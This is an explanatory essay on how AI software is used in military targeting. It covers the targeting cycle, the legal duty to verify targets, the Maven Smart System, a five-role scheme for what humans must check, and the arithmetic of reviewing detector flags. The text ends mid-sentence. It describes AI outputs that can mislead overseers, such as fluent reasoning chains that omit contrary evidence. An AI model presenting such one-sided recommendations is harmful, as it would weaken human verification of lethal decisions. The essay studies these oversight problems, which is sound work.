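# What AI Does in Military Targeting and What Humans Must Check

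## How a target is chosen and who must check it

Military targeting is the process of choosing what to act against in a war, matching a weapon or some other means to it, and assessing the result. The armed forces of the United States and its NATO allies follow a six-phase targeting cycle, and many people work on a single target before anyone fires at it. AI software is now used in several of those phases to label vehicles in drone video, search intelligence documents and rank the aircraft that could carry out a strike. The people who use these outputs must still check that they are correct, and the law of war places a version of that duty on anyone who plans or decides on an attack.

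NATO's definition of a target covers any area, structure, object, person or group that a lethal or non-lethal capability can affect. The United States has entered a formal reservation to this definition because its own is narrower, but both include buildings.

### One building, six phases

In a hypothetical case, an analyst suspects that an armed group assembles rockets in a two-storey workshop on the edge of a town. Trucks come to the workshop at night, and there is a clinic two doors away.

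Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine for joint targeting, the process begins before anyone has noticed the building. In phase 1, the commander of the joint force issues guidance that sets the objectives, the priorities among targets, the criteria for identifying them, and who may validate targets or approve the target list on the commander's behalf. A rocket workshop matters if the objective is to stop rocket fire, but under a different objective it may never go further in the process, however sure the analyst is.

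Phase 2, target development, is one of the longest. Analysts first study the whole system the group uses to obtain, build, move and fire its rockets, then pick out individual places within it. Once they have picked out the workshop, someone nominates it for development and opens an electronic target folder under a unique identifying number. The folder holds the intelligence on the building along with operational, planning and legal information. When the folder meets the command's quality standards, the workshop goes on a list of candidate targets.

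Two checks follow, called vetting and validation. Vetting tests whether the intelligence is right, for example whether the enemy uses a building in the way described in the target folder. Validation tests whether striking the building would serve the commander's guidance and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when a force may fire. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to describe how NATO forces do this. The questions at validation include whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive, what harm to civilians is likely, and what would happen if the target were left alone.

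Sources disagree on whether every target should be vetted. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional. The commander asks for it when the risk of mischaracterising a target is high or the target may also have a civilian use. Their stated reason is that vetting everything would strain the intelligence agencies and take resources from the risky cases. Ekelhof holds that staff should vet every target before nomination, since an unvetted one can lead to a mistaken attack and a breach of the law. The American doctrine reserves vetting for buildings like the workshop, which has a plausible civilian use, but somebody must first notice that the target is doubtful.

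Once the workshop is validated, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions on striking it. The air, land, maritime or special operations component can then propose it for attack in a given period. This is the workshop's second target nomination, a formal proposal to add something to a list of targets. The first started its file. Staff merge the components' nominations into one prioritised list for the commander. In the NATO practice that Ekelhof describes, the chief targeting officer, the legal adviser and the director of operations, among others, brief the commander at a targeting board before a target goes on that list. The commander then approves the target, rejects it, or suspends it, for instance because the intelligence is inadequate.

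The clinic is on a separate list, the no-strike list, which names places that the law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Staff update it continuously. If the workshop were on it too, perhaps because it used to be a school, the commander would have to get it removed before a strike could lawfully go ahead. Checking the list is reliable only if the copy is current. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes air planners keeping target lists in spreadsheets and slides that different commands struggle to synchronise. A planner with an old copy can go on preparing a strike against a building that colleagues have already moved to the no-strike list. This can happen without AI, and a shared database is a sensible remedy.

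In phase 3, specialists work out which weapon would have the desired effect on the workshop, and trained staff produce a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the harm to civilians and civilian property. The estimate helps the commander judge proportionality, meaning whether that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the expected harm exceeds set limits, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

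In Phase 4, the commander gives final approval to the prioritised targets, decides which weapon or other means to use against each, and assigns them to the components. Orders go to the unit that will carry out the strike.

The lawyer in this process advises on the decision but does not make it. A building that would normally be civilian is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If the rocket makers move out, the workshop may become an ordinary civilian building again. A lawyer can say with some confidence that a working rocket factory is a lawful target, but the analysts must determine whether this workshop is a working rocket factory tonight, and the legal advice depends on their answer.

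That is why phase 5, the strike itself, includes another round of checks. The crew or the operations centre must obtain positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty, under the rules in force, that the object or person is a lawful target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it as identification from observing and analysing the target's characteristics, by eye or through electronic and other technical means. Their definition doesn't include a percentage. If it becomes apparent that the workshop is no longer a lawful objective, the force must cancel or suspend the attack. Phase 6 is the damage assessment, which covers damage to the clinic. Ekelhof notes that harm to civilians may not show from the air, so a proper assessment can require people on the ground.

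Ekelhof roughly estimates that intelligence staff perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. Their errors can persist through later stages of the process. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American strike on the Kunduz hospital in 2015 as mistakes made despite large staffs and rigorous procedures.

### When there is no time for a folder

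So far the workshop has gone through deliberate targeting, the process that produces planned strikes. For air attacks, the standard timeline is 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day's missions, and the target list closes 36 hours before that day begins. The research behind the folder may be much older, because analyzing an enemy system can take months.

Suppose a drone crew sees a truck with a rocket launcher pull into the workshop's yard. Nobody has planned for the truck, and it may leave in ten minutes. This calls for dynamic targeting, which compresses the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. "Find" detects something that might be a target. "Fix" confirms what it is and exactly where it is, and includes positive identification. The crew or other sensors then track it while staff validate it, check the restrictions, estimate the collateral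 damage and obtain a decision. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the first two steps can nearly merge, with much less coordination and a shorter approval.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to deliberate and dynamic strikes, but they accept that a dynamic target may be described in less detail. They consider a target's development complete when there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. This rule is sensible, but it leaves room for judgement about how much intelligence is enough. A launcher is easy to recognise, so a thin file may do. If the crew has seen only a truck, and the case against it rests on the building it drove into, the lack of a fuller file is a serious problem.

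### The duty to verify

The duty to check targets comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military and are not civilians, civilian objects, or under special protection. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, and Israel is not a party. But the duty extends beyond the treaty. In its 2005 study of customary law, the law that binds states through their general practice, the International Committee of the Red Cross lists the same obligation as a rule for every party to a conflict. American doctrine also directs planners to ensure that attacks fall on military objectives and not on civilian objects.

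Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, treat the cycle as how armed forces put the duty of precaution into practice. On that view, vetting the workshop is a large part of how the commander complies with the law.

Much depends on the word "feasible". When they ratified the protocol, Britain and several other states declared that they understand it to mean what is practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. The word doesn't set a number of sources, a minimum time or a level of probability. A force that has watched the workshop for a week can do more than a patrol under fire from its windows, so the law requires more of that force.

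AI makes the gap harder to ignore, because if software saves an analyst five hours on a folder, it is unclear whether the analyst must spend any of them on checking. If software also proposes buildings faster than the staff can examine them, a commander might argue that fuller verification was not feasible. That argument looks weak for planned strikes, because the commander chose the pace and Article 57 binds the people who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. The argument is stronger for the launcher in the yard, where the enemy's actions determine how much time there is to check.

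### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that gives people information or recommendations but does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) takes this definition from the Red Cross. Decision support is much older than current AI. For example, a simple program can work out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Systems that learn from data are harder to follow from input to output.

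Some officers think the most important distinction is whether AI supports or controls the kill chain, the sequence from identifying a target to striking it. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI "supporting the kill chain" from AI "controlling" it in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. His test is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

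A permitted system can still fail the test. Ekelhof points out that target selection takes place over several phases, much of it far from any weapon. Software that picks the workshop out of ten thousand buildings has done a good part of the selecting, even if a human later gives the order. Nadibaidze and colleagues do not assume that "support" systems support the people using them, because some uses appear to diminish the human role. Dorsey and Bo similarly say that Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023 could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Knowing that a human gives the final order establishes who is responsible for releasing the weapon, but not how much that person knew.

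### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented decision-support system in use is the American Maven Smart System, a software platform whose main integrator is the data company Palantir. It is the part most users see of Project Maven, a wider programme that the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its forces and that includes automated target recognition. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description of the system, drawing on unpublished Palantir documents, public demonstrations and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

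The user sees a map that combines drone and satellite imagery, radar, intercepted signals, documents, and the positions of friendly forces. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search the video and draw a yellow box around anything they classify as a potential target, and a human can confirm or correct the label. On the same screen, the user can select a detected target, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and watch the result. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, answer questions about uploaded documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude did this work until a contract dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to order its suppliers to remove it. CSIS could not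 say which company's model would replace it.

The Maven Smart System had about 20,000 users in May 2025. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that by March 2026 every US combatant command had the system and the Pentagon was making it a permanent budget programme. In September, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users above 100,000, citing a Pentagon official. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps then opened the system to all its commands and organisations, under a licence expansion that *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) dates to 1 October. Not all of these users choose targets, since the platform is also used for planning, general command work and sharing intelligence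 with allies. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief credits it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

CSIS concludes that the system can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence is about speed and staffing, including the more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS gives no error rates, so this evidence cannot show whether rigor and judgment were maintained.

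### Verifying and approving

Verifying an output means establishing from evidence that it is right before relying on it, while approving it means authorising the next step. In the targeting cycle, these tasks fall largely to different people. The analysts who vet the workshop cannot order a strike on it, and the commander who orders the strike has rarely studied the imagery. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that vetting clarifies the risk and uncertainty of a target without limiting the commander's authority to engage it. A commander may reasonably rely on the staff's checks if the staff carried them out, but an approval in the log shows only that an authorised person consented, not that anyone compared the folder with the building.

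Software can make it easier both to verify a target and to approve one, but it helps approval more. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. His figures are from memory, but if they are even roughly right, putting the evidence on one screen greatly helps anyone trying to verify a target. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that once a human approves a target, the Maven system itself sends the target information and the orders to fire to the artillery. They also warn that officers who once learned to double-check what they received may come to believe that the system has already cross-checked everything.

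People must still bear the verification burden, which is the time, skill, evidence and attention needed to verify an AI output. It falls on the operator, meaning anyone who must act on or approve the output, whether analyst, targeting officer, lawyer or commander. Its size depends on the claim. If the system labels an object in the workshop's yard "truck", an analyst can look at the same image and, if the picture is sharp, agree or disagree within seconds. If it labels the building "rocket workshop", looking harder at the roof will not settle the question. The analyst needs to know which signs of rocket assembly are visible from outside, and needs evidence that did not feed the original label, such as an intercepted call or a report from someone who has been inside. Getting that evidence may take days, and it may not exist, yet the operator can accept either label with one click.

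## Sorting AI's roles by what they ask of the human

A commander with a limited staff needs to know in advance which AI outputs will be as easy to check as "truck" and which will be as hard as "rocket workshop". Devitt (2024), a chapter in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, offers one way to tell. It divides targeting AI into five roles and says what a human must do to check each. The chapter is mainly about moral responsibility and spends only about a page on the roles, but few other schemes start from what the human has to do.

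### Devitt's five roles

Devitt considers software that takes over thinking for which people in targeting would normally be morally and legally responsible. This excludes programs that only steer a drone or monitor its engine. The roles are perceiving, remembering, understanding, imagining and reasoning. These names come from human psychology but describe the software's job, so the scheme applies whether or not a machine really understands anything.

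In the perceiving role, the AI labels an object, such as a road, bridge, building or person. The "truck" in the workshop's yard is an example. Devitt writes that a human might need to verify the object or trust the label. The need is greater for military objects because developers have far fewer training pictures of them than of cats and dogs. The system can flag something that is not a target or miss something that is. Either way, the operator has to notice the error, which adds to cognitive load, the demand on a person's limited attention and working memory.

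*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes that the South Korean maker of the Cheongeom anti-tank missile reportedly trained its targeting algorithm on more than 800,000 frames. That is 3.7 to 9.25 hours of video, depending on the frame rate, and Wood and colleagues doubt that it is enough. Running time is a poor measure, though, because 800,000 well-chosen stills can show much more variety than nine hours of continuous film. An operator would do better to ask whether the frames include vehicles like the one in view, at night and half under a tarpaulin, which the number of frames does not show.

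In the remembering role, AI answers questions from records, including past cases, procedures, rules of engagement and the law of war. In Devitt's example, an officer asks a large language model trained on the military's own documents about precedents. One or more experts must then verify that the system has interpreted the documents "correctly or reasonably", and vouch for the interpretation. If the rules set a minimum distance between a strike and a clinic, anyone can look up the number to check that the system's answer is correct. Whether the rule also covers a clinic that closed last month is a legal judgement, so experts must decide whether the answer is reasonable, and two good lawyers may disagree.

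The check is also easier when the software finds documents and people read them. Wood and colleagues have few worries about GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool for searching defence policy, partly because staff use it far more to find documents than to produce text. A tool that paraphrases can replace a legal term with an everyday synonym, which changes the rule without making an obvious mistake.

In the understanding role, which produces the label "rocket workshop", the software combines several sources into an account of what is happening. In Devitt's examples, it uses thermal images, location and past movements to form a theory of who is crossing an area and why, or suggests who is at a meeting and for what purpose. Devitt asks that the human know the edge cases where combining sources tends to go wrong and the circumstances where it is most reliable. This check is limited, because an analyst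 who knows that the system does badly with garages has a reason to doubt the label but still does not know what is inside the building.

Operators also cannot learn the edge cases by looking at outputs one at a time. Devitt describes a model that learned to predict serious COVID-19 from whether patients were lying down when scanned, because the sickest patients usually were. Its predictions could have looked good in the hospital that supplied the scans, but testing it on seriously ill patients who were standing up would reveal the flaw. An armed force has to run similar tests before the system reaches the operations room.

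In the imagining role, the software produces new options. Devitt's example is a military asking a language model for innovative tactics, given its personnel, equipment, time limit and rules of engagement. For the workshop, the model might suggest watching the supply road and stopping the trucks instead of bombing the building. The human must weigh the idea against experience, the military objective, and their own goals, values and ethical judgement. Staff can look up whether the road is the only one into town, but they have to judge for themselves whether leaving the workshop standing for another week is worth the risk.

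Reasoning is a larger role, in which the software compares hypotheses, asks for missing information, recommends caution where it is due, and breaks a goal into smaller tasks. Devitt's example is AutoGPT, an experimental program from 2023 that set its own sub-goals. A human must audit the steps and the reasoning before vouching for the result. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, describes a newer design of this kind. A central program splits a request among specialised agents, each of which can use only some of the data and tools. When the system uses radar, intercepted signals and intelligence reports to estimate a threat, it shows the operator the chain of evidence along with the estimate.

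A traceable chain makes an audit possible, but the system also produces the chain. The chain may cite a real source at every step and still omit the one report that contradicts its conclusion. Devitt also warns that a fluent explanation can persuade an operator to agree while making them less likely to think critically, and cites research in which explanations added to cognitive load without improving the decision.

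The scheme is conceptual, and Devitt reports no measurements of how long each check takes, how often people get it right, or whether two people would assign the same output to the same role. The text first appeared as a preprint, *Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022). Devitt's September 2023 revision has the same five roles and checks as the published chapter, apart from small wording changes, so publication added no evidence for them.

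The table below keeps Devitt's roles and adds what an operator would need in order to carry out the checks.

| Role | Output | Question to answer | Evidence needed | Is there a right answer to check against? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | A label on an object, such as "truck" | Is that what the object is? | The original image, a sharper one, or another sensor | Yes, and often within reach | A false alarm or a miss |
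| Remembering | An answer drawn from records or rules | Do the documents support it, and are they current? | The documents themselves, and an expert where the meaning is disputed | Yes for what a document contains, only partly for what it means | An outdated record or an altered legal term |
| Understanding | An account of who people are or what a place is for | Would an innocent explanation fit the evidence equally well? | Sources that did not feed the account, and test results from similar cases | Yes, but often out of reach before a strike | A harmless pattern taken for a hostile one |
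| Imagining | A new option, tactic or plan | Would it work, and is it lawful and worth doing? | The facts behind its assumptions, and the judgement of planners, lawyers and the commander | No single one, though its assumptions can be false | A plausible plan built on a false assumption |
| Reasoning | An argument that leads to a recommendation | Does each step follow, and what has been left out? | The source behind each step, and any evidence against the conclusion | Yes for the facts and the logic, no for the weighing of values | A fluent argument that omits contrary evidence |

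The column on right answers best explains why some checks are hard. The workshop either makes rockets or it does not, so the label is either right or wrong, but the staff may not be able to find out which before the strike. More time and better sources would help them. People reviewing a proposed plan may agree on the facts and still disagree about the plan, so more time may only prolong the argument.

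The legal duty to verify a target requires more than passing one row of the table. Sari (2026), in a paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, splits that duty into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and individuation, which ties all of this to the actual person or object that the force is about to attack. A correct "truck" label contributes to the first element, but it does not establish that the truck is a military objective or that it is the one an informant described yesterday. Sari argues that the duty continues until someone or something has identified the actual target, so an operator cannot fully discharge it just by switching on an autonomous weapon. By the same reasoning, staff who check a target folder on Monday have not completed the duty for a strike on Thursday.

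### Sorting by stage and by use

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers an older scheme, drawn from research on automation in general. It is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Its ten-point scale for decisions runs from a computer that gives no help to one that acts without consulting anyone. Two neighbouring levels in the middle matter a great deal in targeting. At the lower one, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a set time.

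Devitt's roles fit this model only loosely. Perceiving is mostly acquisition, although deciding that a grey shape is a truck involves some analysis. Remembering could count as acquisition or analysis. Understanding is analysis, imagining is part of selecting a decision, and reasoning involves both. Devitt includes no role for carrying out a decision because the chapter is about thinking that people hand over to machines.

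The stage model has an advantage over the five roles because it captures how much the machine leaves for the human to do. Suppose the software recommends an aircraft for the strike on the workshop. If it lists every available aircraft, the targeting officer can compare them. If it names only one, the officer has to think of the alternatives unaided. If it assigns that aircraft unless the officer objects within thirty seconds, the officer has only that long to think of them. Devitt's scheme does not separate these cases. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* explains "degree of automation", a later idea that combines the model's two parts. An alarm that names the problem is more automated than one that only signals that something is wrong, and a system that also advises a response is more automated still.

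Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by Kaber, agree with him that such models, which are based on human information processing, may not match how people behave in complex systems. They want the field to shift from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real systems face. Their doubt plausibly applies to targeting. An analyst watching the workshop may return to the video after reading an intercept, change the search, and reject a plan because of something in the original image. The stages still usefully describe what the software does, even if the analyst does not work through them in order.

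Wood and colleagues take a third approach and sort systems by what armed forces use them for. Their categories are decision support, autonomous targeting, process optimisation (maintenance, refuelling, wargames) and bureaucracy. Within decision support, they separate intelligence processing from target nomination. They call the taxonomy loose and incomplete, and it is meant to stop people from criticising "AI" as though it were one thing. In their examples, a face-recognition system may produce false matches or work less well for some ethnic groups, while software that monitors radio traffic may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious.

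Sorting by use can still separate outputs that need the same check. Wood and colleagues consider nomination systems more worrying than intelligence systems because people may let a nomination system decide who lives or dies. They add in a footnote that both kinds can make exactly the same mistakes, with the same severity, and that only the significance of the output differs. Checking the label "rocket workshop" therefore takes the same evidence whether it appears in an intelligence summary or on a list of proposed targets, though the check is more urgent for the target list because a strike is closer.

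The boundary between the two uses is also unstable. Wood and colleagues classify Palantir's MetaConstellation as intelligence processing. It combines satellite, radar, acoustic and social-media data, detects objects, extracts information from text, sends alerts when conditions the user has set are met, and answers questions in ordinary language. In Devitt's terms, it perceives, remembers and at least begins to understand, so a single user may need to check it in three different ways. But Wood and colleagues also note that its recommendations could make it a core contributor to strikes. Dorsey and Bo see the same shift more widely, as support systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets.

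Israel's Lavender system falls into a different category in each scheme. Wood and colleagues rely on press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, who said that the system gives people a risk score based on signs such as phone contacts, social-media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Wood and colleagues list it under target nomination. In the stage model, the score is analysis, while the ranked list comes close to decision selection. Devitt's scheme would class it as understanding, since it infers what someone is from scattered traces. Only Devitt's category directs the operator to the hard part of the check, which is whether the person has another reason for moving house so often.

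Devitt's scheme is therefore the best guide to the kind of checking an output needs, although it has no data behind it. It sorts outputs by the claim they contain, which determines what could prove them wrong. The stage model adds how much room the human has left to decide, and the taxonomy by use adds how close the output is to a strike. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021) makes finer divisions, splitting the naval kill chain into 28 functions and matching AI methods to them. This helps an engineer choose a method, but the officer who receives the result still has to work out what claim it contains.

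### How errors pass from one role to the next

The table lists each role separately, but in practice the roles build on one another. A proposal to strike the workshop depends on an account of what the building is for, and that account depends on labelled objects and retrieved records. Suppose a detection model labels a load of drainpipes as rocket tubes. A search then finds an old report that an armed group once owned the building. Another program combines the two into an assessment that the group assembles rockets there, and a planning tool recommends a strike at two in the morning, when the trucks are in the yard. The commander's staff may carefully examine the timing, the weapon and the blast radius without ever checking whether the objects are rocket tubes.

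Errors add up when a proposal depends on several parts. Suppose the label, the record and the inference drawn from them are each right nine times out of ten, and the proposal is sound only if all three are right. If their errors are unrelated, the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, so more than a quarter of such proposals would have a false basis.

The calculation changes if the pieces of evidence support the conclusion separately. If the pipes, an intercepted call and an informant each point to rockets independently, together they make a stronger case than any one of them alone. Software can make a chain of dependent inferences look like independent evidence. Once the pipes are labeled "rocket tubes", a program may search the records for rockets near that address and return a weak report that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The folder now appears to contain two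 sources that agree, but the report is there only because of the label. If someone then saves the conclusion to the database, a later search can return it as a third source.

Uncertainty can also be lost between programs. A detector may label an object a rocket with 60 per cent confidence, but the next program may receive only the word "rocket". Misses are even harder to catch at a later stage, because a false alarm at least puts something on the screen for people to question. If the software fails to detect a family sleeping behind the workshop, the estimate of civilian harm leaves them out, and the middle of the night looks like the safest time to strike.

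The best-documented example in Devitt's chapter is the crash in Arizona in which an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a highway. The software had kept reclassifying her as a series of separate cars instead of one continuous object. It identified a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the impact, then changed the label to "other" at 1.5 seconds. Only then did it generate a plan to steer around her, but it could not do so. The alert to the test driver, who was on her phone, came 0.2 seconds before the impact. A better steering plan would have helped little by then, because the unstable label had used up the time. People usually have hours to recheck the image before a planned strike, but not when the target is a launcher that may drive off in ten minutes.

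A related failure in military cases is miscorrelation, in which a force has correct information about a threat but attaches it to the wrong place or vehicle. This can happen when a car carrying civilians has taken the place of the one the force was following. Devitt draws on a study by Lewis for the Center for Naval Analyses, which examined more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm and found that some happened this way. Rereading the intelligence would not reveal the error, because the intelligence is correct. Someone has to compare the vehicle now on the screen with the one in the file, which is the element Sari calls individuation.

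The same study suggests using AI to break the chain. Software could warn of a possible miscorrelation, civilians passing near the target, changes since the collateral damage estimate, or a protected symbol such as a red cross on a roof. These warnings are promising because they add new evidence late in the process, when the plan is otherwise hardest to reopen. They are an independent check only if they are unlikely to fail for the same reason as the original output. A new image of the workshop helps if the family has moved into view. But if the original detector missed them because it cannot detect people lying under blankets, it will probably miss them again in the new image.

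For the same reason, it matters where a force puts its human checks. The Brazilian *Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* requires human approval before any recommendation can affect operations or weapons. By that point the drainpipes are one item in a chain of evidence, and the approving officer may not be trained to read images. An image analyst could have settled the matter by looking at the load before the label went into the folder.

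## Estimating how much checking a system creates

An image analyst could have recognized the drainpipes by looking at one picture, but a detector that searches a whole region may produce hundreds of such pictures a day. A force can estimate this workload before it switches the system on if it knows how many objects the system will examine, what share of them are targets, how often the system misses a target, how often it flags something that isn't one, and how long one check takes.

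Software can now search imagery so quickly that searching is no longer the slow part. Defense One's *The Increasingly Automated Hunt for Mobile Missile Launchers* (2016) described a $10 million American project to pick out launcher-shaped objects in satellite and drone imagery. Part of the difficulty was limiting how often the system alerted analysts. In a study covered by SpaceNews, software searched 90,000 square kilometres for missile sites in under an hour and matched human analysts' 90 per cent accuracy in locating them. That percentage alone is not enough to estimate how much people must review, because the amount also depends on how many harmless places the software flags.

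### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector examines images of 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are rocket launchers. The base rate, the share of examined objects that the system is meant to find, is 1 per cent. The detector finds 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 95 launchers and 495 other vehicles, so only 16 per cent of its 590 flags are correct.

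That 16 per cent is the detector's positive predictive value, the share of a system's flags that are correct:

positive predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [(base rate × hit rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

The hit rate is the share of launchers that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other vehicles that it flags. About five in six of the detector's flags are wrong, because there are 99 other vehicles for every launcher and even a small false-alarm rate among them produces a lot of flags. An officer who hears that the detector is "95 per cent accurate" may wrongly expect 19 flags in 20 to be right.

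At three minutes per flag, one analyst needs 29.5 hours to review every flag and spends almost 25 of those hours on vehicles that are not launchers. The detector may finish its search in an hour, but a mobile launcher could be in another district before the analyst finishes the review.

If 10 per cent of the vehicles are launchers, the same detector flags 950 launchers and 450 other vehicles, so 68 per cent of its flags are right. The extra flags raise the total work to 70 hours, but the analyst finds a launcher every four or five minutes instead of every nineteen. A force can raise the base rate by pointing the detector at places where other intelligence suggests there are launchers, such as the roads around the workshop, but it then learns nothing from the detector about launchers elsewhere.

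### A second look at the same evidence

If a human reviewer then passes 95 per cent of the true flags and removes 90 per cent of the false ones, about 90 launchers and 50 other vehicles remain flagged. This is a large improvement, since 65 per cent of the flags are now correct, but about a third of the vehicles that both a machine and a trained analyst have called launchers are still something else.

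The result is much worse if the reviewer has only the image that misled the detector. Suppose the reviewer still passes 95 per cent of the true flags but removes only half of the false ones. Then about 248 harmless vehicles stay on the list with the 90 launchers, so launchers make up only 27 per cent of the list.

Before the detector runs, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. The detector is 19 times as likely to flag a launcher as another vehicle, so a flag raises the odds to 19 to 99, a probability of about 16 per cent. Approval in the better review multiplies those odds by 9.5 (95 per cent divided by 10 per cent), while approval in the review of the same misleading image multiplies them by only 1.9. A reviewer who approved everything would leave them unchanged.

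The reviewer's 90 per cent has to come from a test on the detector's own false flags. An analyst who correctly dismisses 90 per cent of ordinary trucks may do far worse on trucks that look enough like launchers to fool the software. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures this with "excess joint error", how much more often the human and the AI are both wrong than they would be if their errors were unrelated. Suppose the analyst would mistake 10 per cent of all the harmless vehicles for launchers. If the errors were unrelated, the analyst and the software would both misjudge 0.5 per cent of those vehicles, or roughly 50. In the bad case, they both misjudge 2.5 per cent. The excess is two percentage points, which puts 198 more harmless vehicles on the list with an analyst's confirmation.

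An independent check uses different evidence from the output it tests, so that both are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. To check a suspected launcher, an analyst could use a radar image or a photograph from another angle. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) treats evidence as separate cues and defines overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. If the overlap is half, only half of the AI's evidence is new to the human. Someone who ignores the overlap counts the shared evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes this error as mistaking agreement between sources for independent corroboration.

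In a mathematical model by Kong and colleagues, a more capable AI can make the human and AI together less accurate when their overlap is high, because it supplies more evidence to double-count. If a stronger AI draws more cues at random from the same pool, its average overlap with the human stays the same. By that reasoning, buying a better detector that works from the same kind of imagery does not make the analyst's check any more independent. When the researchers applied the model to 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help, they found the opposite problem, with people giving the AI's information about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The overlap in this experiment was too small to show clearly whether people allowed for it.

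A second AI system can check the first one's output quickly, but it may repeat the same errors. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), 136 people and four AI models judged whether photographs were real or AI-generated. All four models accepted every real photograph, and on average they missed more than half of the fakes. They all did worst on fakes from the same image generator, catching between 1 and 14 per cent of them, while the people caught nearly half. The pictures showed things like damaged goods, so the figures may not apply to military imagery, but they are a good reason to test two detectors for shared errors before counting them as two sources.

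Human errors are not fully independent of the machine's either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors working with AI, cites evidence from breast screening that the lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. It adds that a hospital can audit this shared weakness only where it can establish the right answer. In targeting, a launcher under a tarpaulin is probably hard for both the detector and the analyst to identify, and the force may never learn what the tarpaulin covered.

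### Moving the alarm threshold

Most detectors give each object a score and flag those above a threshold. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, models the scores as two overlapping bell curves, one for launchers and one for other vehicles. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). Moving the threshold doesn't change d′, so reducing false alarms this way increases misses, and vice versa.

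The detector in the example has a d′ of about 3.3. If its scores follow the two curves, a stricter and a looser threshold would have these effects on the same 10,000 vehicles:

| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Review at three minutes a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 20 | 71 | 53% | 7.6 hours |
| Original | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% | 29.5 hours |
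| Loose | 99 | 1 | 1,660 | 6% | 88 hours |

Moving from the strict threshold to the original one finds 15 more launchers and adds about an hour and a half of review for each. Moving from the original threshold to the loose one finds four more and adds nearly 15 hours of review for each. Only a more sensitive detector or additional evidence can reduce both missed launchers and false alarms at the same time.

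Where to put the threshold depends on how bad each error is. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for the best setting. It tells the person or machine how many times likelier the evidence must be to come from a launcher than from another vehicle before it is worth a flag:

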